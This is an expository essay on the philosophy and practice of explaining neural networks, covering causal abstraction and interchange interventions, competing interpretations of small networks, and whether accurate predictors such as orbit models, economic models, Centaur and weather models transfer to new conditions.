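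The usual experiment is an *interchange intervention*, which copies a value from one run of the model into another. Suppose researchers think a language model adds by the school method. Adding 27 and 64 requires carrying a 1, but adding 18 and 11 does not. The researchers run the model on 18 + 11, record the state of the part that supposedly holds the carry, and put that state into the same part while the model adds 27 and 64. If they have found the carry, the model should now answer 81 instead of 91. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps after which the model gives the answer that the algorithm would give under the same swap. This test is weaker than the constructive condition because it uses only values from real runs. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) shows that it amounts to checking that condition on a restricted set of states.

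Networks often spread one piece of information over many neurons, so researchers first redescribe a layer using an *alignment map*. Suppose two neurons hold 5 and 3 in one run and 4 and 0 in another. We can describe them by their sum and difference, which are 8 and 2 in the first run and 4 and 4 in the second. To give the first run the second run's sum but keep its own difference, we set the neurons to 3 and 1. This lets us swap the sum even though no single neuron holds it.

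Geiger and other colleagues needed such a map for a network that judged whether two pairs of objects showed the same relation. The correct answer was "same" if the objects matched in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two answers. No separate groups of neurons matched these steps, but the researchers found the steps after rotating the layer's coordinates.

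### Reading the parts and reading the behaviour

Gauderis and colleagues describe a model by a diagram of components and wires, together with the function *f* that each component *f* computes. They call the diagram the model's syntax and the functions its semantics. Their "semantics" is therefore about what the components compute. Meanings in the ordinary sense come from two further maps, both of which lead to explanations that people can understand. One, I_S, gives each component an explanation according to its place in the diagram. The other, I_C, gives each function an explanation according to what it does. A *compositional interpretation* requires them to agree:

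I_S = I_C ∘ ·.

An explanation of a component based on the diagram must match an explanation based on what the component computes. Suppose the diagram of an adding circuit labels one component "carry". Someone who tests that component alone finds that it switches on whenever at least two of its three inputs are on, and also concludes that it computes a carry. If the label had been "fault alarm", the two explanations would have conflicted. Two components with the same function must therefore receive the same explanation, wherever they are in the diagram.

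Gauderis and colleagues notice that this condition has a trivial solution, which is to describe every component as "a mathematical function". They therefore also require that someone could rebuild each component's function from its explanation, to within a chosen tolerance ε:

*d*(*f*, I_C\*(I_S(*f*))) ≤ ε.

Here I_C\* turns an explanation back into a function, and *d* measures how far that function is from the original. The explanation "a mathematical function" fails because nobody could rebuild a carry from that phrase alone. But many wrong explanations are more specific, and some are much harder to exclude.

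### One gate, two functions

A certain electronic gate has two inputs and one output, each of which is at either a high or a low voltage. The output is high only when both inputs are high. To say which logical function the gate computes, we have to decide which voltage stands for 1:

| First input | Second input | Output | Reading if high is 1 | Reading if low is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
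| Low | High | Low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| High | Low | Low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| High | High | High | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

If high counts as 1, the gate computes AND, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. If low counts as 1, it computes OR, which gives 1 when at least one input is 1. Both readings are right in every row. Interventions cannot tell them apart, because forcing an input high sets it to 1 on one reading and to 0 on the other, and both readings still predict the output correctly. The lamp box also has a second reading. If dark lamps count as 1 and lit lamps as 0, it computes x + y + 1, subtracting 16 when the total is too large for four lamps.

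The philosopher Oron Shagrir argues that systems that implement several computations at once are a problem for the view that running the right computation is enough for having a mind. On that view, one such system might have several minds. The consequences for explanation are milder, because an engineer can translate any statement about the gate from one reading into the other without loss. Still, a reading of the gate can pass the test without being the only correct one.

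### Rocks and word processors

In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, an abstract machine that moves between a limited number of states by fixed rules. Take an automaton that goes through the states A, B, A, B. A rock is always changing slightly as it warms, cools and wears away, so its exact physical state is different in each of four successive minutes. If we call its states in the first and third minutes "A" and its states in the second and fourth "B", the rock goes through A, B, A, B. We could match the rock to any other automaton by labelling its states in the same way. In 1992, John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him implemented WordStar, an early word processor.

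In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) replies that Putnam's argument fails because implementation also depends on what an object would have done in other circumstances. If somebody had set the lamps differently, the lamp box would have shown a different sum. The key to the rock covers only the four minutes that occurred, so it does not specify what the rock would have done if it had started in state B.

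Even this requirement is too weak when an automaton has no inputs and its states have no parts. An object that contains a clock and a dial can satisfy it for any such automaton, because each setting of the dial can stand for a different starting state. Chalmers therefore uses automata whose states are lists of separate items. Each item must correspond to its own part of the object, and the parts must affect one another as the automaton's rules require. Causal abstraction has much the same requirement and gives researchers a way to test whether it is met.

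Bishop, in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, objects to this use of what would have happened. His concern is with minds, and it may seem odd that someone's experience now should depend on what their brain would have done in a situation that never arose. The objection has less force against explanations, because somebody who asks why the box shows 1000 and not 0110 wants to know what would have made the difference. Whether computation is a physical fact or only a description is still disputed. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) holds that people commit an "abstraction fallacy" when they treat a computational description as part of what a physical process is, rather than just a useful way to describe it.

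### Beliefs and goals for everything

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, proved that a system's behaviour can always be interpreted in terms of beliefs and goals. They describe a system only by the probability of each action after each history of inputs. To interpret it, an observer imagines an environment that responds to the system's actions and sometimes produces a success signal, which the system cannot detect. The interpretation is permissible if no other behaviour would have a higher chance of producing at least one success in that environment. The imagined environment therefore represents both the goals and the beliefs about its surroundings that the observer attributes to the system.

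Every system has some permissible interpretation, because the observer can imagine an environment in which success is impossible. All behaviour is equally good there, including the system's own. Requiring the system's behaviour to be the only best one would exclude such cases, but McGregor and colleagues proved that every deterministic system has an interpretation that meets this requirement too. The observer only has to imagine an environment in which any departure from the system's actual behaviour makes success impossible. An alarm clock that rings at seven can then count as believing that it would have no chance of success if it rang at any other time.

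Random behaviour never meets the stricter requirement, because a system that acts at random mixes several definite courses of action, and if the mixture does as well as possible, so does each course on its own.

Requiring the beliefs to develop sensibly over time does not help either. McGregor and colleagues show that if an interpretation is permissible now, an updated version of it will be permissible at the next step. The update follows Bayes' rule, except that it also assumes the system has not yet succeeded. For example, suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that you have already succeeded and are in X, and a 10 per cent chance that you have failed and are in Y, but you cannot tell which. One action would bring success in X and another in Y. Since only one success counts, you should act as if you were in Y.

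Dennett thought the intentional stance was far more useful for some systems than for others. McGregor and colleagues say that their framework lacks this idea, and doubt that an interpretation like the alarm clock's would ever be much use. They suspect that accounting for a system's limits may solve this. For example, suppose a driver must go straight on at one junction and turn at the next, but cannot tell the junctions apart or remember passing the first. Always turning fails, as does always going straight on. Turning with a probability of one-half succeeds a quarter of the time, and no other probability does better. So once we account for the driver's poor memory, random behaviour can be better than any alternative, and we can learn something about the driver from an interpretation that fits it.

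### Thousands of readings for one small network

The readings of the rock and the alarm clock are contrived, but Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for competing explanations using the standards that researchers apply to real networks. They trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two inputs, two layers of three neurons and one output, so they could list its possible explanations instead of searching for a good one.

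There are many ways to build XOR from simpler gates. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Another is to check whether the first input alone is 1 or the second alone is 1. When both inputs are 1, both methods output 0, but the first method's two checks give 1 and 0, while the second method's both give 0. The two methods are therefore different claims about what happens inside a system that computes XOR.

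Méloux and colleagues first looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that still compute XOR after everything else is removed, and found 85 that did so perfectly. They then looked for interpretations of each circuit's neurons as logic gates, requiring each interpretation to satisfy a commuting condition. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all. They excluded interpretations that differed only by swapping 0 and 1, so the ambiguity between AND and OR does not explain the total.

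They also worked in the other direction, choosing two algorithms for XOR and then searching for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' steps under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

As the number of neurons in each hidden layer rose from two to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. No network had exactly one explanation when the search began with circuits, and fewer than 2 per cent did when it began with algorithms. The team also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

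These totals probably exaggerate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they describe the same algorithm and differ only about which neurons carry it out. Both could be true of a network that holds the same information in two places. XOR also has only four input combinations, so a wrong interpretation has few chances to fail. When the team trained networks to compute several functions at once, the number of explanations fell, with no clear further drop beyond four functions. But however the explanations are counted, the team found that two different algorithms can both pass perfectly.

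### A perfect match with an untrained model

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a much more general result about causal abstraction. If the alignment map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs the task, under all the interchange interventions the algorithm allows. The theorem assumes that the inputs can be listed one by one and that different inputs leave every layer in different states. It also assumes that, for each possible output, every layer has a state that leads to it, and that the network is big enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.

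The assumption about different states explains why the theorem holds. If every input produces a different state in a layer, the state identifies the input, so an unrestricted map can compute from it whatever value the algorithm would have computed by that point, even if the network never computes that value. The map can put the value in a separate coordinate, where the researchers make their swap. When the map converts the swapped values back, the result can be a state of the layer that leads to the algorithm's answer.

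Sutter and colleagues then showed that a computer can learn such maps. They used language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The model's task is to complete a sentence that introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and then describes Kristi giving something to somebody. The correct completion is "Juana". They tested an algorithm that works out whether the giver was named first or second and then picks the other person.

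The most flexible maps were themselves neural networks, with up to eight layers. With these, the algorithm matched the models on 100 per cent of the test swaps even before training, when the models' numbers were still random. An untrained model cannot do the task, so it cannot be using this algorithm to do it. The largest model began to do the task only after about 3,000 steps of training, yet an eight-layer map gave a nearly perfect match at every stage.

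Geiger and colleagues see the theorem as a stronger version of Putnam's and Searle's arguments, because it holds even under the requirements about causes and counterfactuals that were meant to answer them. They are somewhat reassured that the maps are hard to find, and report that even multi-layer reversible networks could not learn them. That failure occurred with one algorithm in a separate experiment on comparing pairs, where accuracy stayed near 50 per cent, but for the language models, reversible networks learned maps that matched perfectly.

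### Limiting the maps

The obvious response is to allow only simple maps. Researchers often use only linear ones, which can rotate, stretch or mix a layer's coordinates but cannot bend them, because information that a linear map can extract is also easy for the next layer to use. In the Pythia experiments, the match under linear maps was poor at first and improved roughly as the model learned the task, as it should in a sensible test.

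Limiting which maps an interpretation can use may exclude true explanations as well as false ones. Geiger and colleagues describe small networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols and stored them in a form that no linear map could separate. Someone who allowed only linear maps would wrongly conclude that the networks did not contain this information.

Linear maps can also make a model seem to use information that it does not use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) begin with a language model that correctly chooses "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. They imagine adding a neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman but has no outgoing connections. A linear map can make this neuron seem to affect the model's output, even though it cannot.

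Suppose this neuron holds −3 for a man and 3 for a woman, and another quantity in the model is −1 for singular and above 1 for plural. For "the man", the two values are −3 and −1, so their sum is −4 and their difference is −2. For "the woman", they are 3 and −1, so their sum is 2. If we put the woman's sum into the man's sentence and keep the difference of −2, the values become 0 and 2. The second value is now in the plural range, so the model continues "the man" with "are". The model therefore seems to use plural verbs after "the woman", which it never does. The map has linked a quantity that differs between the inputs to an unrelated one that controls the output.

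The team found what appears to be a real case in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that gets 99.1 per cent of two-digit sums right. Rotations alone had failed to locate a carried 1 in the model. A slightly more flexible linear map succeeded, and swapping the feature it found changed answers by ten, as changing a carried 1 would in the school method. But the model still got 98.8 per cent of its sums right when the researchers removed the two dimensions containing this feature, compared with about 99.1 per cent when they removed two random dimensions, so it could hardly have been relying on the feature to carry. The researchers could also make the same information about carrying change answers by amounts other than ten, which a carried 1 would not do.

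The removal test is a useful addition because it checks whether the model needs the feature as well as whether the feature can control the answer. A known weakness, which the team acknowledge, is that models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so a small loss of accuracy is strong evidence that the part was unused but does not prove it.

### Charging for the key

We can penalize maps for their length instead of banning complicated ones. This works well for the rock. The key to the lamp box gives the values of four lamps and works for all the settings whose sums fit. The key to the rock needs a new entry for every minute, so a computation of a million steps would require a million entries. That key would be as long as a record of the computation, and anyone who had the record would learn nothing more from the rock.

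Gauderis and colleagues build such a charge into their account. They want the shortest explanation that is still faithful enough, but nobody can easily measure the length of an explanation in a person's own terms. So they bound it:

L(I_S(D)) ≤ L_rep(M) + L_int(M, I_C).

The left-hand side is the length in bits of the shortest description of the explanation of the diagram D. On the right, L_rep is the number of bits needed to describe the model M, which consists of the wiring and the function of each component. L_int is the length in bits of the key that translates those functions into terms the person understands. The inequality holds because anyone who has the model's description and the key can work out the explanation from them, so the explanation never needs more bits than the two together.

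Suppose a model takes 400 bits to describe and its key takes 200, so the explanation needs at most 600. A neater way of dividing the model into parts cuts its description to 250 bits, but the new parts are less familiar, so an engineer now needs a key of 280 bits. The total falls to 530, and the change is worthwhile. A shopkeeper who knows less about circuits might need a key of 400 bits, which would raise the total to 650 and make the explanation worse. The general rule, which Gauderis and colleagues call a *parsimony criterion*, is that a more compact description helps only if it saves at least as many bits as it adds to the key.

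Gauderis and colleagues cannot drop the term that depends on the interpreter, because a computer can shorten the model's description without consulting anyone, and the most compact parts may match no concept that people have. They propose choosing a code that gives short descriptions to structures people usually find easy, such as those with few connections. If the code ranks models in the same order as people's ease of understanding does, every compression also improves the total. But whether it does so is a fact about people that can't be derived mathematically, so the dependence on the interpreter is now in the choice of code instead of the key.

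An algorithm that matches a faulty network perfectly includes the network's errors. Geiger and colleagues point out that we can therefore say the network has misrepresented something only if we prefer a simpler algorithm that fits slightly less well. Penalizing length also gives us a reason to prefer the simpler algorithm.

Simplicity does not always decide between rival readings. "High is 1" and "low is 1" are equally short, so the gate can still be read as either AND or OR. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity could not single out one explanation in their experiments either, and they doubt that we should reject an entirely different account of a network because it uses one more neuron. A lower bound on length also does not prove that an explanation is true. If a false account of the carry were shorter than the true one, we would need some other test to rule it out.

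### Accepting several explanations

Perhaps we should not expect a single answer. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to classical mechanics, which has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations. The two describe motion in different terms but make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever suits the problem. If we want explanations in order to predict and control a network, several may work equally well.

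This is easy to accept for the gate, where both readings imply the same voltages. To choose between them, we can look at what the gate is connected to. Suppose turning a key makes an input high, and the gate opens a safe when two people have both turned their keys. The bank requires both keys, so it is natural to call the gate an AND. Virgo and colleagues leave open that a designer's purpose or an evolutionary history might likewise favour one interpretation of their machines. The counter at the shop door counts customers because of where the shop put it, and we can find that out without examining its internal dynamics.

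The carry in Llama is different because the two accounts of it predict different results when the feature is removed. If the model uses the feature to add, removing it should cause errors in the sums, and if the feature is idle, it should not. Both accounts fit the original swaps, but at most one can be right about the removal, so it would have been a mistake to accept both without running that experiment.

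Geiger and colleagues accept that a system implements any algorithm that some map can match to it, however strange the map, because the match gives a way to control the system. But they deny that every such match is a good explanation. People usually want to know what a system will do with untried inputs, and a strange map is unlikely to help with those. The Pythia experiments support this view. The flexible maps worked on new sentences when the names had appeared in the maps' training data, but the match between the algorithm and the model broke down when the names were new.

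## Whether accurate predictors carry over to new conditions

An account *transfers* if it succeeds under conditions different in kind from those its makers fitted it to. Many people who want explanations to be intelligible, or to give the real causes, also expect such explanations to transfer better than bare forecasts. If they are right, even someone who cares only about prediction has a reason to want an explanation. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts deep learning, where researchers' predictions typically hold only in closely related settings, with physics, where the gravity that makes things fall on Earth also keeps the Moon in orbit. But gravity is a favourable example, because people remember the theories that transferred and forget many that did not. The expectation therefore needs testing on less famous cases.

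### Orbits and forces

In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions very accurately. Newton later explained the ellipses by the force of gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a neural network trained only to predict orbits would also learn the force behind them.

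Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict each planet's next position from the earlier ones. On solar systems outside its training data, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999.

Next they gave the network a new task. By Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is

F = G *m*₁*m*₂/*r*²,

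where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues trained the network further on 1 per cent of the true forces in our own solar system, and its estimates of the forces were poor. They repeated the exercise with 10,000 simulated systems and used a search program to find the formula that best matched the network's estimates. The program returned a different formula for each of five samples. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)), in which distance makes no difference at all, although under Newton's law doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. Distance was missing from three of the five formulas.

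A search program has to return something, and bad estimates will give a strange formula, so it would be a mistake to think that the network contained these five laws. Vafa and colleagues claim only that the network behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. Their comparison was also somewhat uneven, because the same search recovered Newton's law every time from an "oracle" trained on the true masses, positions and velocities, while the transformer had only positions. A light planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, so even a network that used the right physics would have had trouble inferring the force's size from it, though that does not explain why distance was so often missing from the formulas.

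The network therefore transferred very well to new solar systems but badly to a new question about them. This fits Oh and Jin's argument that a network can be reliable without working the way the phenomenon does.

An experiment with the board game Othello suggests how the two results can be compatible. Vafa and colleagues trained several networks on lists of moves, and the networks' top choice for the next move was legal about 90 per cent of the time. They then trained a network to output the whole board. It often got some squares wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same moves as the right one. The network had apparently kept about as much information about the board as it needed to predict the next move. Judging which player has more tiles, for example, requires more information. The networks that kept closer to the true board on other small tasks also did better at this one.

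### Two positions or a hundred

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure with orbits to how Vafa and colleagues had encoded positions. That encoding divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate symbol, so the network started training with no information that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. Liu and colleagues instead used ordinary coordinates, on simpler simulated orbits with one planet each, and varied how many past positions the network could use.

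Newton's theory needs only two of them:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

In the units of the simulation, a planet on a circular orbit at distance 1 has an acceleration of 1 towards its sun, and the time step is 0.2. Suppose its coordinate along one axis goes from 0.980 to 1.000 in one time step. At constant velocity, the next value would be 1.020. Gravity reduces this by 1 × 0.2² = 0.040 to 0.980, which is correct to three decimal places.

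When a network could use only two positions, Liu and colleagues could read the force from its internal values almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.999. When it could use 100 positions, the R² for the force fell to about 0.9, but they could read the dimensions of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998. The first network's method resembled Newton's, and the second's resembled Kepler's. The second network also forecast more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to 100 positions is less sensitive to an error in any one of them.

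Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based network would do better in unfamiliar situations, but they did not test this. There is some reason to expect it, because if a collision knocked the planet onto a new orbit, the force-based network would use only data from the new orbit after two more observations, while most of the 100 positions available to the other network would still come from the old one. However, being able to read a quantity from a network does not prove that the network uses it, as the unused "carry" in Llama showed.

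### Pricing a gamble

Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, tested transfer directly. They collected data from 44 groups of people in 14 earlier papers. Each person had considered gambles with two possible prizes and stated the sure sum they thought each gamble was worth.

Andrews and colleagues compared two economic theories with two "black boxes", one of which was a random forest. The simpler theory, expected utility, assumes that people value money at a changing rate. For gambles with no losses, its prediction *x* for a gamble that pays *a* with probability *p*, and otherwise *b*, satisfies

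*x*ᵏ = *p a*ᵏ + (1 − *p*) *b*ᵏ,

where *k* is a number fitted to the data. The other theory, cumulative prospect theory, also lets people misjudge probabilities and treat losses differently from gains. It has four adjustable numbers.

When Andrews and colleagues fitted and tested the methods on different answers from the same group, both black boxes predicted more accurately than both theories in 38 of the 44 groups. The margin was small. On average, prospect theory's error was 1.06 times the random forest's, and expected utility's was 1.21 times the random forest's.

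They then fitted each method to one group and tested it on another. To allow for some groups being harder to predict, they divided each error by the smallest error any method achieved when fitted to the second group itself. Without the best and worst 5 per cent of results, prospect theory's scores ran from 1.02 to 2.62 and the forest's from 1.02 to 6.42. So the forest sometimes transferred as well as the theory, but its bad results were much worse.

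Andrews and colleagues tested whether the forest had learned the quirks of particular groups. They used data from 30 groups in different countries, nearly all of which had priced the same 27 gambles, and found that the theories and the black boxes transferred about equally well. The forest had no special trouble with new people, but it did badly when the gambles were new.

In their made-up example, someone values an even chance of 10 dollars or nothing at 3 dollars. Expected utility fits this answer if *k* is about 0.58. A single decision tree can also fit it by predicting 3 dollars for every gamble. The person then values at 11 dollars a gamble that pays 20 dollars with probability 1/10 and 10 dollars otherwise. With the same *k*, expected utility predicts just under 11 dollars. The tree still predicts 3 dollars, although the gamble always pays at least 10.

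The real data contained cases almost this extreme. In three of the groups, everyone priced gambles with the same two prizes, and only the probabilities varied. When one of these groups supplied the training data, the forest's error was typically about 5.5 times prospect theory's, compared with 1.4 times when one of the other groups did. The gap also narrowed when Andrews and colleagues trained every method on three groups instead of one. Their main comparison is therefore a hard test for black boxes, which usually train on much broader data.

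### A model of human choices

In psychology, a black box trained on very broad data has transferred better than readable theories. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, fine-tuned the language model Llama 3.1 70B on records of 160 experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. The resulting model, Centaur, uses a description of an experiment and a person's choices so far to assign a probability to each possible next choice.

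Binz and colleagues scored a model by averaging −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the choice the person made, so lower scores are better. They tested Centaur first on new people in familiar experiments, and then on experiments that differed from those in its training data:

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Established psychological models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
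| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

A score of 0.44 means that a model typically assigned a probability of 64 per cent to the choice the person made, and a score of 0.56 means 57 per cent. The new story replaced spaceships with magic carpets. In the experiment with three options, random guessing would score ln 3, or about 1.10. The psychological model did little better than that, while Centaur did about as well as on familiar experiments.

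These comparisons favour Centaur in some ways. Binz and colleagues gave each psychological model one set of parameter values for all participants, taken from the most similar experiment in the training data. For the three-option task, that experiment had two options. Centaur had trained on a much wider range of experiments, including tasks with more than three options, and Llama's earlier training data may well have included descriptions of similar experiments. The results still count against the claim that a predictor nobody can understand must fail first when conditions change.

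Critics of Centaur have focused on what it explains. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanisms of thought. The paper adds that the same method would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, whether or not people produced them. Binz and colleagues had shown that the trained model is fairly specific to people. In a set of economic games it predicted human responses with 64 per cent accuracy, but an artificial player's with only 35 per cent. That does not answer the criticism, which is about what the method could have learned from other data. Centaur's results do show that a model can succeed in new experiments without proposing a mechanism, though the critics are right that such success does not supply one.

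It is also unclear how new those experiments were. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) sorts mental abilities into five domains and finds that Centaur covers three (quantitative knowledge, fluid reasoning and language) but lacks the other two (visual-spatial and sensorimotor abilities). Researchers could write out every experiment in the table as text.

Binz and colleagues also used Centaur to look for an explanation that people could follow. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts, who differed in reliability, approved of them. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, generated a rule: choose the product with more approvals, and if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert. Binz and colleagues scored the rule with a measure that rewards good fit and penalizes adjustable parameters, so lower scores are better. The rule scored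 181.7, which was better than the three rules in the original study but worse than Centaur's 72.5.

They then looked at choices that Centaur had predicted well but the rule had not. In all of them, people chose the product with fewer approvals because a more reliable expert liked it. Suppose that only the best expert approves of product A, while the second and third approve of product B. The rule favours B because it has more approvals. Binz and colleagues replaced the rule with a weighted average of counting approvals and trusting the better experts, so that a person who trusts the best expert enough will choose A. The new model is easy to understand and scored 71.7, slightly better than Centaur.

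Binz and colleagues used Centaur to find which choices were predictable, and therefore which of the rule's errors were worth studying. This is close to Breiman's advice to get accuracy first and then try to understand why. But the experiment had fewer than 100 participants, and they revised the rule after seeing where it failed. They did not test whether the revised rule transfers to other kinds of choice, as Centaur does.

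### Storms stronger than any in the data

Weather forecasting is a harder test of transfer because the events that matter most are rare. In a traditional forecast, a computer divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses physical equations for motion, heat and moisture to calculate how the air in them will change. Newer models learn from decades of past weather instead.

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) compares three of these learned models on 178 tropical cyclones. The two operational models outperformed the leading European physics-based system, and their relative advantage was larger near cyclones than globally. This is good evidence that learned models can handle dangerous weather, but weaker evidence that their accuracy carries over to new conditions, because the historical record they trained on already contained many cyclones.

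Testing transfer to strong storms requires a model trained without them. In 2025, Sun and colleagues removed the stronger cyclones from the training data of FourCastNet, an earlier learned model, and then tested it on storms of category 5, the highest category. It forecast ordinary weather about as accurately as before, but it could not extrapolate from weak cyclones to forecast the category 5 storms accurately. When the team removed the strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, the model kept some of its skill there, apparently because it had learned from similar storms in other oceans.

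A learned model called GraphCast forecast the record rainfall in Dubai in April 2024 well. That much rain was new for the region, but the training data included comparable storms elsewhere, which may explain the model's success. Whether a condition counts as new therefore depends on what one compares it with. Zhang and colleagues found that physics-based forecasts of heat, cold and wind that broke local records were more accurate than those of several learned models.

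The training data also seem to limit the newer models. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* reports that even after further training on a different data set, the models still forecast cyclones with strengths close to those in ERA5, a standard reconstruction of past weather. They did learn the new data set's relation between wind and pressure.

### Is it the structure or the intelligibility?

The economic theories and the physics of the atmosphere are easier to follow than a random forest or a neural network. They also include assumptions about how one case relates to another. Either feature could explain why they transfer well.

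How well a fixed account carries over to new conditions depends only on what it predicts. Suppose a neural network gave exactly the same price as the expected utility formula for every possible gamble. People could read only the formula, but both would succeed and fail on the same gambles. Intelligibility can therefore help only by letting people choose a better account or correct an existing one.

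The evidence also suggests that whether a predictor carries over to new conditions depends more on its structure than on how easy it is to follow. The tree that answers "3 dollars" to everything is very easy to follow, but it transfers terribly. A physics-based weather forecast involves far too many calculations for anyone to follow from start to finish, but its equations for moving air still apply when the wind is stronger than any on record. Liu and colleagues got a network to represent forces by limiting it to two positions, which did not make the network any more readable. *Teaching Economics to the Machines* trains a neural network first on artificial data generated by an economic theory and then on real data. The resulting model is still a neural network, but it contains structure from the theory, and it priced financial options much better than either the theory alone or a network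 trained only on real data.

Structure helps only if it still holds under the new conditions. The psychological model had plenty of structure, but its parameters were fitted to a task with two options, and it did little better than guessing when there were three. Training on broader data can partly substitute for structure. FourCastNet kept some skill at forecasting strong storms in one ocean if it had been trained on strong storms in another, and the forest did better when it was trained on more groups. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) lists bargaining, choice under uncertainty, and people's future jobs and wages among the areas where machine learning now predicts better than classic economic models.

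A model that predicts well under new conditions does not necessarily describe how people decide. Expected utility carried over to new gambles, although nobody values a gamble by raising dollars to the power 0.58. It is an "as if" assumption of the kind Friedman defended in 1953. It probably carries over because it captures some stable facts about people's choices, such as that they prefer more money to less and never value a gamble below its worst prize.

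People who understand how a model works can sometimes foresee where it will fail. A random forest's prediction is an average of answers in its training data. Anyone who knows this can tell, without following its trees, that a forest trained on answers of 10 dollars or less will never predict 11. The economists in Andrews's team could likewise see why data from a group that had priced only one pair of prizes was a poor basis for prediction. By contrast, the only way to find out whether Centaur will accurately predict the results of a new experiment is to run the experiment or find a similar one.

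### Teaching grandmasters

If people could learn what an opaque program has learned, they might get both its accuracy and this kind of warning. AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without studying any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could still recover many human chess concepts from the network's internal values. But in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found that the early layers of another strong chess network represented such concepts with up to 85 per cent accuracy, while the deeper layers, which were responsible for its best play, did so with only 50 to 65 per cent.

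Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people did not already have. They represented a concept as a list of numbers, *v*, with one number for each internal value in a layer of the network. To find one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with a worse line that it had considered. If *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the layer's values at the same point in the two lines, *v* must satisfy

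*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

at every step, where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. Many lists satisfy this, so the team chose the one whose numbers had the smallest total size, which makes most of them zero.

The team tested the concepts they found this way on weaker versions of AlphaZero from earlier in its training. They kept a concept only if a version that seldom chose the right moves could learn it from examples. This test removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts as useless for teaching. The team then removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder because those concepts matched patterns in human games too well. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both steps.

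Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of the rest. Each player attempted puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Three players' scores out of 12 rose from 0 to 5, from 4 to 7 and from 3 to 5, while the fourth player's rose from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Their combined score rose from 25 per cent to 47 per cent. Of the 13 concepts, they improved on eight, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

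In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved his bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, inviting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour has a purpose, although it looks like a wasted move. Black's pawn move leaves a weakness near the king, and several moves later White can give up the queen and come out ahead, a sacrifice that would lose without the pawn move. Anyone who plays chess can understand AlphaZero's reason once somebody points it out, and can check it on a board.

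It is less clear what concept connects this puzzle to others. Schut and colleagues never gave the grandmasters a name or description for any concept, and they warn that their own descriptions may miss part of the concepts. If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, they learned them as a skill, much as de Regt's physicists have a feeling for what a theory implies. They could find the right move more often without being able to say exactly what those moves had in common.

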